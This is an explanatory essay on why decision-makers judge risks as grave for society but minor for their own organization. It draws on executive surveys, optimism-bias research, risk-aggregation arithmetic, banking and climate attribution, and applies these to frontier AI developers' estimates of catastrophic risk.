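# Why decision-makers see risks as serious for society but minor for their own organization

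## Judging a risk for society and for one's own organization

Leaders often judge a risk to be serious for society but minor for their own organization. The society-organization gap is the difference between how serious a leader considers a risk for society and how serious the same leader considers it for, or from, their own organization. Pollsters have recorded a version of this gap among finance chiefs for decades, and psychologists have studied a similar one in private individuals since at least the 1980s. A leader who shows the gap may be deceiving themselves, or may be right, since a danger that is large for a whole country can be small for most of the organizations in it.

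Artificial intelligence has made this gap more important. Some leaders of the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have warned that the technology could bring catastrophe, meaning very many deaths or a lasting loss of human control. They continue to build it despite these warnings. But most of the evidence on how leaders come to see a risk as serious for society and minor for their own organization comes from settings very different from AI.

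### Finance chiefs and the economy

Duke University's business school started the CFO Survey in 1996 and now runs it with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. Each quarter, CFOs and other financial decision-makers at US firms rate their optimism about the US economy and about their own company's financial prospects on a scale from 0 to 100. In the third quarter of 2026, respondents from a little over 510 firms gave their own companies an average of 69.7 and the economy 60.3, according to the Richmond Fed's *Data & Results* (2026). The averages in the previous quarter were 70.7 and 60.6.

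The difference is long-standing, though its size varies. In the third quarter of 2019, Duke University (2019) reported scores of 67.1 for the company and 62.6 for the economy, a gap of four and a half points. The gap was about six points in the second quarter of 2021, when the scores were 74.9 and 69.0 (World Economic Forum, *This is what CFOs think about the US economy*, 2021). After inflation and cost pressure set in, the economy's score fell to 54.8 in the first quarter of 2022, while the companies' score only edged down to 69.6, a gap of almost fifteen points (InsuranceNewsNet, *Richmond Fed*). Across these five quarters, the economy's score varied by about fourteen points and the companies' score by about eight.

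John Graham, the finance professor who has directed the survey since 1997, said in an interview for Dialogue's *The trouble with tariffs* that people tend to be a "little bit more confident" in their own firm's performance than in the economy. He recalled an exception during Donald Trump's first term, when the economy's score caught up with the companies' score and briefly passed it. Right after the 2016 election, optimism about the economy jumped while optimism about one's own firm rose only slightly. In Duke University's *CFO Survey*, Graham compared this to what happened when Shinzo Abe won office in Japan and when Dilma Rousseff lost it in Brazil. The tariffs of April 2025 lowered confidence in the economy a good deal and confidence in one's own firm by less.

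The finance chiefs are rating business prospects, not the risk of catastrophe. Their scale has no unit that could be checked against an outcome, and an answer of 70 is not a probability. When WRAL TechWire, a North Carolina business news site, suggested to Graham that it seemed odd for executives to be upbeat about their firms and worried about a recession, he replied that the rating for one's own firm concerns how the firm will manage its own products and customers. On that reading, the two ratings don't conflict, because a company with a good plan and loyal customers can expect a decent year in a bad economy.

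Other polls also mostly find business leaders more optimistic about their own company than about the economy. In November 2025, 41% of 241 senior US accountants and finance executives were optimistic about their own company and 28% about the US economy, according to *Economic Optimism Edges Down and Company Outlook Improves* (2025), a release from AICPA and CIMA, two linked professional bodies for accountants. The Journal of Accountancy's *Optimism, while tempered, is up among finance leaders* reports that the figures had risen to 47% and almost 40% by February 2026. But the pattern can reverse. In the Alliance of CEOs' *1Q 2026 Business Barometer* (2026), which covers 207 business leaders, pessimism about their own businesses doubled in a quarter when their views of the global economy were neutral.

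Leaders also seem to act on the two judgments separately. Peck (2026), in *CEO confidence drops into negative territory*, reported that 41% of 131 chief executives of very large US companies expected the economy to worsen, up from 19% three months earlier, but that most of them had kept their spending plans. In a poll the accounting firm KPMG released the same day, 89% of US chief executives expected to add staff over the next three years.

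### Harm anywhere, harm to us, harm from us

A leader who calls a risk serious or minor may be judging how likely the harm is to happen anywhere, how likely it is to affect their own organization, or how likely their organization is to cause it.

Suppose the director of a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses puts the chance of a severe pandemic in the next decade at one in ten, the chance that a pandemic will shut the laboratory at slightly less, and the chance that a pandemic will start in the laboratory's own freezers at one in ten thousand. All three estimates can be correct. The chance of a shutdown is the risk *to* the organization. The chance of a leak is the risk *from* the organization, and it matters most for how staff ought to handle the samples. If asked whether pandemics are "a serious risk for the laboratory", the director could honestly answer yes or no, depending on which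 estimate comes to mind.

The two risks also differ in who bears the loss when a firm underestimates them. The firm bears the loss from a risk to itself, so its leaders have a strong motive to estimate that risk accurately. It may bear very little of the loss from a risk it creates for others, though it does bear some through lawsuits or a damaged reputation. "If something bad happens, your brand name is going to be tarnished," an engineer at a manufacturing company said in an interview for *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025), a study by Just Capital, a nonprofit that polls Americans about corporate conduct. How much the firm loses depends on whether anyone can trace the harm to it and whether it still exists to be sued.

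If a catastrophe is large enough, the risk to society and the risk to one's own organization are nearly the same. A company on high ground can escape a flood, but no company would survive human extinction. The head of a frontier developer who thinks AI could end human control over the future therefore cannot coherently believe that the risk to their own company is small. They can coherently believe that the risk *from* their company is small, because the disaster would probably come from someone else's models. That belief needs separate evidence about how the company's models behave and how well it controls them.

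In most psychological studies of risk, participants estimate the chance that something bad will happen to them, such as falling ill, being robbed or having an accident. People who underestimate these risks may or may not also underestimate their chance of harming others, so the findings should not be applied directly to AI companies. They are still relevant, because the idea that people judge a risk to society and a risk to themselves separately comes from this research.

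### Two judgments in one head

In the early 1980s, some studies found that news reports change people's sense of risk and others did not. In 1984 the psychologists Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook suggested that both sides could be right, because people judge a risk to society separately from the risk to themselves. Under their impersonal impact hypothesis, media reports change people's views of how common and important a problem is in society but have little effect on their estimates of their own risk. Their three studies supported the hypothesis and found that the two judgments were distinct.

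The finance chiefs look like a good illustration. They presumably learn about the economy largely from the news and about their company from its own books, and their average score for the economy swings more than the one for their companies. But averaging could also explain this difference. All five hundred respondents rate the same economy, so a shock to it moves their answers together, whereas each rates a different company, so one firm's bad quarter offsets another's good one. The companies' average would be steadier even if the news influenced every respondent's two judgments equally. Distinguishing these explanations would require following the same people to see whether a given piece of news changes one of their answers but not the other, which is much closer to what Tyler and Cook were trying to find out.

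The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to measure both judgments in a large sample while the danger was live. Globig, Blain and Sharot (2022), in *Perceptions of personal and public risk*, surveyed 1,145 Americans in the last week of March 2020, as states were issuing stay-at-home orders. Nearly 90% rated the virus a high danger to the health of the human population. Participants also compared their own chance of infection with that of others of their age and gender: 36% thought theirs was lower, 19% thought it was higher, and the rest saw no difference. (Rating one's own risk below that of similar people is comparative optimism.)

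That comparison is weak because one question is about danger to humanity and the other is about catching a virus, so the answers could differ without anyone treating themselves as a special case. Globig and colleagues addressed this a month later by asking 683 of the same people how likely *a person* was to get COVID-19 and how likely *they themselves* were to get it. A large gap remained, with about 61% calling infection likely for a person and 31% calling it likely for themselves. Some of that gap may have been accurate, since someone who has stayed at home for a month is less likely to catch the virus than the average person.

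Participants who thought they were less at risk than their peers were happier, but participants' views of the danger to the public had no detectable link to their happiness. Both judgments were associated with anxiety. People who saw a great danger to the public reported more hand-washing and distancing, while people's estimates of their own risk made no detectable difference to either behaviour.

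If the same held for leaders, those who were worried for society would take precautions even while feeling safe themselves. But the study is weak evidence for this, because it is correlational and the behaviour is self-reported. In the follow-up group, about 98% counted as compliant at both dates, so the finding about behaviour depends on the few people who weren't. Delaying a product is also much more expensive than washing one's hands. And although distancing protects other people, the analysis included no estimate of the participant's chance of infecting somebody else, which would correspond to the risk an organization poses to others.

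People with a stronger sense of control over their lives rated both the personal and the public danger lower. This may matter more for executives, who have more control than most people and probably feel that they do. Globig and colleagues also point to signs of the same split between personal and public risk in other areas. After the 2008 crash, people were more pessimistic about their country's finances than about their own, and surveys on climate change have found that people worry little about their own region and more about the nation and the planet.

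### What executives have answered about AI

Surveys of executives about AI show that the gap is far from universal, and they also show how easily the three questions run together.

Many business leaders are not alarmed for society. In Just Capital's poll of 111 corporate leaders in the autumn of 2025, 93% expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, against 58% of the public. The question was about effects anywhere, with harms weighed against benefits, and some leaders did worry about particular harms. Asked to rank five AI safety risks, 65% put disinformation in their top two and 49% put malicious use there, but only 21% chose loss of control. Most of these executives had no grave view of catastrophe to contrast with a mild view of the risk to their own company.

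In a later wave, in April 2026, corporate leaders were asked about society and their own company in the same questionnaire. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that 90% of 105 leaders expected AI to be good for society and 98% expected it to be good for their own company. Leaders were again more optimistic about their own company, but in a sample this small the difference is about eight people.

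Chief executives sound more worried about AI when they are asked about risks instead of net benefit. In February 2026, 142 chief executives named the main business risks for their industries, and AI and new technology came out on top, just ahead of geopolitics, according to *US CEO Confidence*, a quarterly release from The Conference Board, a business research group. Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026) put the share at 60%. Respondents could evidently choose several risks, since the three leading shares a quarter earlier add up to 168%, so the 60% did not necessarily put AI first. The question covers harm that reaches the respondent, though it asks about the whole industry rather than the company. By October, Peck reported, concern about AI had risen significantly again, and 94% of the chief executives listed cybersecurity threats, which are also mostly harms to a company,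 among their top AI-related concerns.

Some leaders do expect AI to hurt their own firms. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported in January 2026 on another Conference Board poll, in which 38% of US chief executives said AI would have a negative impact on their companies that year, the highest share of any country. This seems hard to reconcile with Just Capital's 98%, but the two polls cover different periods, and a leader can expect a bad year and still expect a net gain.

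The largest of these surveys is also the most exact about whose risk it means. Beasley, Branson and Pagach, in *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks*, worked with AICPA and CIMA to question 1,735 executives around the world in the autumn of 2025. They asked how far generative AI counted as a top risk "for your organization". The answers split almost evenly:

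| Place of AI among the organization's risks | All 1,735 | 453 organizations whose business AI is already changing substantially |
|---|---|---|
| In the top ten | 23% | 44% |
| A top concern, outside the top ten | 23% | 25% |
| On the risk register, lower down | 30% | 23% |
| Not an important risk | 24% | 8% |

This question is worded as one about risk to the organization, but the examples Beasley and colleagues give are more mixed: chatbots that mislead customers, biased forecasts, and product designs that turn out to be unsafe. In these cases the customer is harmed first, and the company is harmed later, if at all. An executive who puts AI in the top ten may well be thinking of harm the company would do to others, but is likely to rate it by the damage to the company.

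The 60% of answers that named AI a leading risk for the industry and the 23% that named it a top-ten risk for the organization come from samples too different to compare directly. The Conference Board polls the heads of very large US companies, while a third of the executives in the survey by Beasley and colleagues work for organizations with less than $10 million in revenue, and about two-thirds are outside North America. Size doesn't explain the whole gap, since the top-ten share was still only 28% among organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

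No pollster in this group asked executives how likely their own company was to cause serious harm with AI. Just Capital came closest, with questions about the environment. In 2025, roughly a third of corporate leaders expected companies' growing use of AI to damage the environment, and 42% said that environmental impact was not part of their own company's AI strategy. These answers show a gap between what leaders expect of companies in general and what they do in their own, but little about how they rate their own company's contribution to the damage.

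### Five explanations

A leader might judge a risk serious for society but minor for their own organization for five main reasons. The estimate may be accurate because the organization is less exposed or less dangerous than most. The leader may have an optimism bias, expecting bad events to be less likely for themselves than the evidence supports. The organization's method of estimating risk may produce low numbers regardless of what its members privately think. Responsibility may diffuse, so that each actor feels less duty to act as more actors share the danger. Finally, the leader may see the danger as a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each gains by not holding back, so restraint by one organization seems to put it at a disadvantage and achieve nothing.

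These explanations can all apply to the same group of leaders, and not all of them involve misjudging the risk. A leader who feels little responsibility, or who thinks nothing would change if only their organization stopped, can accurately judge the harm it might do and still treat that harm as minor.

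## When a lower estimate for one's own organization is correct

Suppose a country has a hundred laboratories that store dangerous viruses, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak in any given year. The chance of a leak somewhere in the country is then about 9.5% a year, which should alarm the health minister. Each director can also correctly say that a leak from their own laboratory is very unlikely. The national risk is higher only because it covers all hundred laboratories.

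A lower risk estimate for one's own organization than for society is not by itself an error. The gap between the two estimates may be the wrong size, but people can only tell if both estimates are numerical.

### Adding up the risks from several firms

Take a disaster that any one of n firms could cause on its own, and let p₁, p₂ and so on stand for each firm's chance of causing it over a fixed period. If the failures are independent, meaning that one firm's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance R that at least one firm causes the disaster is

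R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one firm does *not* cause the disaster. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that no firm does, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one does.

Suppose five firms together create a 10% risk, and each independently contributes the same risk, p. Then (1 − p)⁵ = 0.9, so p is about 2.1%. (It is slightly more than 2% because more than one firm could fail.) A chief executive who puts the industry's risk at 10% and their own firm's at 2.1% is correct, even though the first estimate is nearly five times the second.

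Now suppose all five chief executives agree on the 10%, but each reports 0.5% for their own firm. Together, their estimates give a risk of 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. The other 7.5 percentage points must come from somewhere, but none of the five attributes them to their own firm.

Any one of the five could still be right. If one firm's risk is 0.5%, the other four must average about 2.5% each. Even four of the five could be right, provided the fifth firm's risk is about 8.2%. Most, but not all, firms in an industry can therefore be safer than the average firm. A chief executive who believes the 0.5% estimate must also believe that at least one other firm is several times more dangerous, and it is fair to ask which one and why.

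The exact figures depend on independence, but the underlying test does not. The sum of the individual risks is the expected number of firms that will cause the disaster. The chance that at least one firm will do so can't exceed that expected number, however the failures are linked. If the list of possible culprits is complete, then

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≥ R

Organizations' estimates of their own risk should add up to at least the estimated risk that any of them will fail. If that risk is 10% and five organizations each report 0.5%, their estimates total only 2.5%, so either one of the numbers is wrong or the list is missing an organization. A total above 10% doesn't indicate an error, because failures can overlap.

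The test applies to risks that organizations create. For risks they face, their estimates should average out to the actual rate. If a tenth of the firms in an industry will suffer a ruinous cyberattack next year, the firms' estimates of their own risk should average 10%. A well-defended firm can correctly estimate far less, as long as others estimate more.

A common cause makes low estimates harder to defend. Suppose there is a 6% chance that all five firms rely on the same flawed safety technique, and that the flaw would lead every one of them to disaster. If the total risk is still 10%, each firm has only about a 0.9% chance of causing a disaster through its own failings. Its full chance of causing one is about 6.8%, more than three times the earlier figure for the same total. A firm might report only the 0.9%, on the grounds that the shared flaw is the industry's problem. If all five did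 that, their reports would add up to about 4.3% and leave out the largest single source of danger. How to capture interdependencies in risk models is still an unsolved question for AI developers, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

The missing risk may also come from outside the five, such as from a secret government programme or a company nobody has founded yet. These outsiders would need a combined risk of about 7.7% to close the gap. If every newcomer were as safe as the five say they are, it would take 21 firms in all to reach 10%. Someone who expects a crowded field can consistently believe both numbers, but the argument then depends entirely on the outsiders, so a leader who makes it should be able to describe them. Theft of a model is hard to classify because it is partly a failure of the firm guarding it.

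Firms' risk estimates can be added together only if they refer to the same harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which looks for a common measure behind AI companies' risk limits, cites the definition in two US state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both count a risk as catastrophic if it contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Human extinction would also meet this definition, so a firm's estimate for catastrophic harm can't be lower than its estimate for extinction. A firm that reports a 0.5% risk of catastrophic harm while accepting an equal share of a 10% extinction risk contradicts itself, even though the two figures use different definitions of harm.

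### Today's product and the next ten years

The two estimates also have to cover the same period to be comparable. A 10% risk for the field over ten years is about 1% a year if it is spread evenly, and a firm that accounts for a fifth of that has a risk of about 0.2% a year. The firm can therefore report 0.2% for itself for the coming year and 10% for the field over the decade without claiming to be safer than other firms.

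The risk may also be concentrated in products that don't exist yet. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, has called the risk from existing models low and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Both can be true. Suppose a firm releases five generations of a product over the decade, with risks of 0.01%, 0.04%, 0.15%, 0.5% and 1.4%. Together they come to about 2.1%, the firm's equal share of 10%, and the first release contributes about a two-hundredth of that. The firm can truthfully call today's product very safe, but that is almost no guide to the danger it will create over the decade.

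A firm in this position that accepts an equal share of the field's risk must expect to sell something over a hundred times as dangerous as its current product. Otherwise it must expect its later products to be safer than its rivals', or expect to stop before it reaches the dangerous ones. Tests of the current product are poor evidence for either expectation, because both depend on how the firm will behave under competitive pressure that may be heavier than today's. A public commitment to stop at a stated level of capability would be better evidence, if outsiders could check it.

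### Total contribution and marginal risk

So far each p has been a firm's total contribution, the chance that its own product causes the disaster. A firm's marginal risk is how much the overall risk would fall if the firm stopped.

If two firms, A and B, each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%. If A stops, the remaining risk depends on who takes over its business.

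| If A stops | Risk that remains | A's marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes over A's business | 5% | 4.75 points |
| B takes over half, and its own risk rises to 7.4% | 7.4% | 2.35 points |
| B takes over all of it, and its own risk rises to 9.75% | 9.75% | 0 |

A's product is equally dangerous in every row. (If a more careless firm took over, A's marginal risk would be negative, which is a familiar argument for staying in a race.)

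If A would take over all of B's business in the same way, both firms could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the industry has a 9.75% chance of disaster that would disappear if they both stopped. Marginal risks don't have to add up to the total, so the coherence test can't detect a firm that reports them.

The claim "our marginal risk is small" is mostly about what competitors would do, so evidence for it is not evidence that "the risk from our product is small." A firm with a dangerous product has a small marginal risk if another firm is ready to sell one just as dangerous. Marginal risk can also be large when a firm's own product is safe, if the firm publishes methods that careless firms then use or if its success pushes them to hurry.

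Whether a lower estimate is correct depends largely on the baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models that anyone can download and run, recommends comparing a new release with existing tools and proprietary models. A release that only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere adds minimal risk. For misuse of AI, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a different baseline, the harm that would occur without AI. Against that baseline, five equally dangerous models all count as dangerous, whereas if each were compared with the models before it, every one after the first would look nearly harmless. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models, so a firm that calls its marginal risk small may not have measured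 it.

### One bank's share of a crisis

These calculations all assume that a single firm could cause the whole disaster, but much of the harm in a financial crisis comes from how institutions affect each other.

Some banks pose little risk to the financial system. In 1995 the Bank of England let the merchant bank Barings fail because it expected no material impact on other banks, and it was right. In September 2008 the US authorities rescued the insurer AIG because they feared its failure would materially harm other institutions. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, developed a way to measure how much each institution contributes to system-wide risk.

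The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what a member adds to every possible group. In one example, three parties produce 4 units each when they work alone. The pairs produce 9 (A and B), 10 (A and C) and 11 (B and C), and all three together produce 15. The solo figures add up to 12, so working together adds 3 units. A produces 4 alone, adds 5 to B or 6 to C (5.5 on average), and adds 4 to the other two together. A's share is the average of these three figures, 4.5. The same calculation gives B 5 and C 5.5, and the three shares add up to 15.

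Three banks could each accurately report 4 units of risk when the system as a whole carries 15, so the reports together would miss a fifth of the danger. Their leaders would be wrong to treat the three reports as a full account of the system's risk.

Tarashev and colleagues also modelled twenty banks of equal size, each with a 0.1% chance of default. They then raised the exposure of ten of them to a shared risk factor, as might happen if those banks all lent to the same sectors. The ten banks' share of the system's risk rose from 44% to about 60%, and the expected loss in a severe crisis rose from 4.0% to 6.8% of the system's size. No bank's own chance of default had changed, so a chief executive at one of the ten would have been right to say that the bank was as safe as ever, even though it now contributed more to the system's risk.

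The right estimate also depends on an organization's size. In another of their models, each big bank was about five times as large as a small one but carried about eighteen times as much of the risk. A small bank can therefore be right to say that its share of the risk is well below its share of the market.

Whether a lower estimate is correct can also depend on how risk is measured. *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks* (Drehmann and Tarashev, 2011) compares two ways of dividing the total risk to the system among banks. When one bank's loan to another raises that risk, the first method assigns the whole increase to the lender, and the second splits it equally between the two. Either method is coherent if every bank uses it. But if the borrower uses the first and the lender uses the second, the borrower reports none of the increase, the lender reports half, and neither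 reports the rest.

### One emitter's share of warming

Nearly every contributor to global warming is responsible for a small share of it. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, traced 0.67 °C of the roughly 1.30 °C of warming by 2023 to 180 fossil fuel and cement producers. Fourteen of them accounted for 0.33 °C, about as much as the other 166 combined. The remaining 0.63 °C of warming came from other sources, including farming, land use and gases the study didn't assign to anyone.

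They also ran something close to the coherence test on individual heatwaves. They calculated each producer's effect on a heatwave's probability twice, once by removing the producer from the actual world and once by adding it to a world without any of the 180 producers. The two results differed because the effects aren't linear, so they averaged them. They then added up all the producers' contributions and compared the sum with the heatwave's total probability. They dropped one event, in Cyprus in 2022, because the two didn't match.

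A small share of a very large harm can still be large. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Callahan and Mankin (2025) estimated that Chevron was responsible for about 0.025 °C of the more than 1 °C of warming by 2020. They estimated that the extreme heat from its emissions cost the world about $2 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a range of roughly $0.8 trillion to $3.6 trillion. The losses attributed to a producer also depend on the starting year. A producer with 5% of global emissions is responsible for $4.2 trillion of such losses if the count starts in 1850, and $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990.

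These are total contributions. Callahan and Mankin hold the global oil trade constant, so no rival sells more oil when Chevron's emissions are removed from the model. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) estimated how rivals would respond in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*. When one producer withdraws a barrel, the price rises, other producers pump more and consumers use less. The study's central estimates put the net saving at 40–50% of the barrel's emissions, so replacement is substantial but partial. Replacement would be complete only if buyers ignored the price or the price didn't change.

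Courts have disagreed about how much it should matter that others could take an organization's place. In 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal refused to order Shell to cut emissions from customers' use of its fuel by 45%, partly because other companies could take over the trade (Lexxion, *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024*, 2024). The same court had found this kind of substitution irrelevant in an earlier case against the Dutch state (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The Dutch Supreme Court is expected to rule on the Shell case in early 2027 (Setzer and Merner, 2026).

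A German court accepted a cruder version of the argument when a Peruvian farmer sued the energy company RWE over the danger that a glacial lake would flood his property. RWE accounts for about 0.38% of global emissions, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*. The court found no causation because the flood risk would still exist without RWE's emissions, as the law firm Ashurst explains. By that reasoning, no emitter is responsible for any of the danger. An appeal court rejected the farmer's claim in 2025 but said that a polluter could have to pay in proportion to its share, AFP (2025) reported.

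### What would show a gap to be an error

The clearest sign of an error is that leaders' estimates for their own organizations add up to much less than the total they all accept for the field. If those estimates cover the same harm and period and use the same method, at least one leader is wrong unless they can attribute the difference to outside actors or interactions.

A single leader's gap is harder to judge, because one firm may really be the exception. The gap is an error if the leader compares figures that measure different things, such as the field's total risk over a decade and the firm's marginal risk from its current product. It is also an error if the leader's reason for the lower figure is false. A firm that says it is four times safer than its rivals should have better security and fewer near misses than they do, and an auditor can check that.

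Waiting to see whether a disaster happens would provide little evidence about whether the firms' estimates are right. If the five firms are right to report 0.5% each and nobody else adds any risk, the chance of a decade without a disaster is 97.5%. If the true total is 10%, the chance is 90%. A decade without a disaster is therefore only about 1.08 times as likely if the firms are right as it is if the true total is 10%.

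That leaves estimates made in advance, which firms have a motive to keep low. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that setting a maximum acceptable risk gives companies more reason to produce low estimates, and suggests that regulators may have to make their own. A regulator who applied one method to all five firms could at least add the five estimates together.

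## Optimism bias about one's own organization

A leader who rates their own organization's risk as low may be right. Psychologists therefore look for the error in groups, because a group's members can't on average be safer than the group's average. When their answers imply that they are, the group shows comparative optimism, which most researchers took for decades as proof of optimism bias.

The psychologist Neil Weinstein established the method in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how much their own chances of 42 events differed from their classmates'. On average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events, such as owning a home or living past 80, and less likely to experience the bad ones, such as lung cancer or a heart attack before 40. In 2020 Chan and Feldman repeated a 1984 study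 by Weinstein and again found that people rated their own risk as lower than other people's. The effect was about 0.4 standard deviations, weaker than in the original, according to FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in a database of replications.

### One question or two

Researchers ask people to compare their own risk with other people's either directly or indirectly, as Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd explain in a review of the field. In the direct method, people rate how likely they are to get heart disease, for example, compared with the average person of their age and sex, usually on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). In the indirect method, they rate their own chance and the average person's chance separately, and the researcher subtracts one from the other. The direct method and scales with fewer points both tend to produce more apparent optimism, according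 to *I Am Fine but You Are Not* (Rhee, Ryu and Kim, 2005).

The two methods can also produce different patterns. In *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, Kruger and Burrus gave 50 students a list of 28 events, half desirable and half undesirable, with common and rare events in each half. When the students compared themselves directly with the average person in their course, they thought common events were more likely to happen to them and rare events less likely, whether the events were good or bad. They therefore seemed optimistic about rare illnesses but pessimistic about rare strokes of luck. The separate ratings showed optimism about all four kinds of event.

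Finance chiefs in the CFO Survey rate the economy and their own company separately. The gap between the two scores doesn't measure comparative optimism, even though the separate ratings resemble the indirect method, because an economy isn't a similar company. To measure it, a pollster would have to ask about "a typical firm of your size in your industry".

### Control, self-focus and vague others

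People are more optimistic about risks they think they can control. Rhee and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 21 studies in which the correlation between felt control and optimistic bias was 0.49, which is large for psychology. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* reports a survey of nearly 8,700 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. They felt they had a fair amount of control over whether they caught the virus, but very little over how ill it would make them. They were more optimistic for themselves than for other people about both risks, but the gap was much larger for catching the virus (0.80 standard deviations) than for the severity of the illness (0.35). The difference in felt control explained only part of the difference between these gaps.

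People are sometimes right to feel in control. A non-smoker has a lower risk of lung cancer than the average person, since the average includes smokers. People go wrong when they forget that others can take precautions too.

Kruger and Burrus think much of the effect comes from people giving too little thought to others' chances. People asked whether they are less likely than others to have a heart attack before 40, for example, say yes because their own chance is low, even though it's low for nearly everyone. An executive asked whether their firm is less likely than others to be bankrupted by hackers might likewise think of their own backups and security staff and give little thought to everyone else's. If this is what happens, executives should rate their firms as more likely than others to suffer common nuisances, such as an employee clicking on a fraudulent link, whereas ordinary optimism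 would lead them to rate their firms as less likely.

How people rate their own risk also depends on whom they compare themselves with. In a 1986 study by Perloff and Fetzer, college students rated their own risk below that of the average student, but roughly equal to that of their closest friend, a sibling or a parent of the same sex, according to *The effect of target group size on risk judgments and unrealistic optimism*. People asked about a vague "average person" may picture somebody unusually vulnerable, which is harder to do with a friend.

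According to *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions*, Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd's review found that comparative optimism shrinks when people compare themselves with someone close, can't control the event, have already experienced it, or will soon get feedback. Leaders judging the risk of an unprecedented disaster have no experience of it and can expect no feedback until it happens, so two of these conditions are missing.

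None of these mechanisms requires wishful thinking. Yeşim Orhun, Alain Cohn and Collin Raymond looked for it among employees whose workplaces were reopening during the pandemic on dates the employees had not chosen. As the date approached, people became relatively more optimistic about the extra risk of infection, according to the abstract reprinted in *Guesstimates* (Lewis, 2024). If the same holds for leaders of organizations, they will be most optimistic about a product's risks just before its launch, when the estimate matters most. That is a guess, since employees ordered back to an office have less say in the matter than an executive with a launch date.

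### Executives and the security of their own firms

The closest evidence on leaders comes from computer security. Rhee, Ryu and Kim (2012), in *Unrealistic optimism on information security management*, surveyed executives who run firms' information systems and found that they considered their own firms less vulnerable than others. The difference was larger when they compared their firm with a distant one, with which they shared less information. It was also associated with the executives' feeling that they could control security threats.

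The three researchers found the same pattern in their 2005 study. The participants were 248 master's students in business who had jobs, not executives. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the risk to their own information systems at 3.88, a friend's at 4.27 and an average other person's at 4.85. They rated control in the opposite order, at 4.86 for themselves, 4.62 for the friend and 4.07 for the average person. Students who felt more in control rated their own risk lower and other people's risk higher, which widened the gap.

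The finding about distant firms has two possible explanations. Executives may think badly of strangers, as the idea of a vague other would suggest. Or they may know what precautions their own firm and its partners take, know nothing about a distant firm, and sensibly assume that it is no better than average. In that case executives at a well-run firm would be right to see a gap, but the executives in an industry couldn't all be right. To find out which of them were wrong, someone would have to compare their ratings with later breaches, or at least with an outside auditor's view.

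A cruder version of this result appears in industry polls. TechRadar's *Should cybersecurity overconfidence be on your threat radar?* reports a 2023 survey by Kyndryl, an IT services company, in which 65% of IT decision-makers rated their organization as ahead of others in its readiness for disruption and only 8% rated it as even somewhat behind. Two-thirds of firms can be above the mean, though not above the median, so the article overstates its case when it calls this mathematically impossible. The least prepared firms may also not have answered. Kyndryl has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells help to firms worried about disruption.

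Entrepreneurs' forecasts can be checked against what happened. In a 1988 study by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, which Rhee and colleagues describe, 81% of 2,994 entrepreneurs put their business's chance of survival above 70%, and a third were certain of success. Fewer than a quarter of businesses survived. This error can't come from a misleading comparison with other people, since the benchmark is the real survival rate.

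### How unbiased people can look optimistic

In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Harris and Hahn (2011) argued that most of the evidence for comparative optimism might not show optimism at all. They showed that unbiased answers can produce the usual pattern for purely statistical reasons. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) explained the problem with an example in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*.

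About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. Suppose that everybody knows their own future and answers Weinstein's kind of question honestly on the scale from −3 to +3. The 6% who will get the disease choose +3. The other 94% choose a modest −1, since their risk is zero and the average is only 6%. The mean answer is

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would report this as optimism, even though nobody has made a mistake. For the answers to average zero, the 6% would have to choose a number more than fifteen times as far from zero as everyone else's, but the scale stops at 3.

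Small samples add to the problem. If one firm in a hundred will suffer a ruinous breach next year, a random sample of fifty firms has about a 60% chance of including none of those firms. All fifty executives could then correctly say that their risk is below average.

The remaining effect arises because people tend to overestimate how common rare events are. Suppose a disease affects 5% of people, but everybody believes it affects 10%. Each person also has some evidence about their own risk, such as a family history, that is right 80% of the time. If they correctly combine this evidence with the 10% figure, those whose evidence points to the disease will put their own risk at about 31%, and the rest will put theirs at about 2.7%. Since the evidence points to the disease for 23% of people, estimates of one's own risk average 9.2%, which is below the 10% people give for the average person. They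 therefore appear optimistic about themselves, even though their average estimate of their own risk is nearly double the true 5%.

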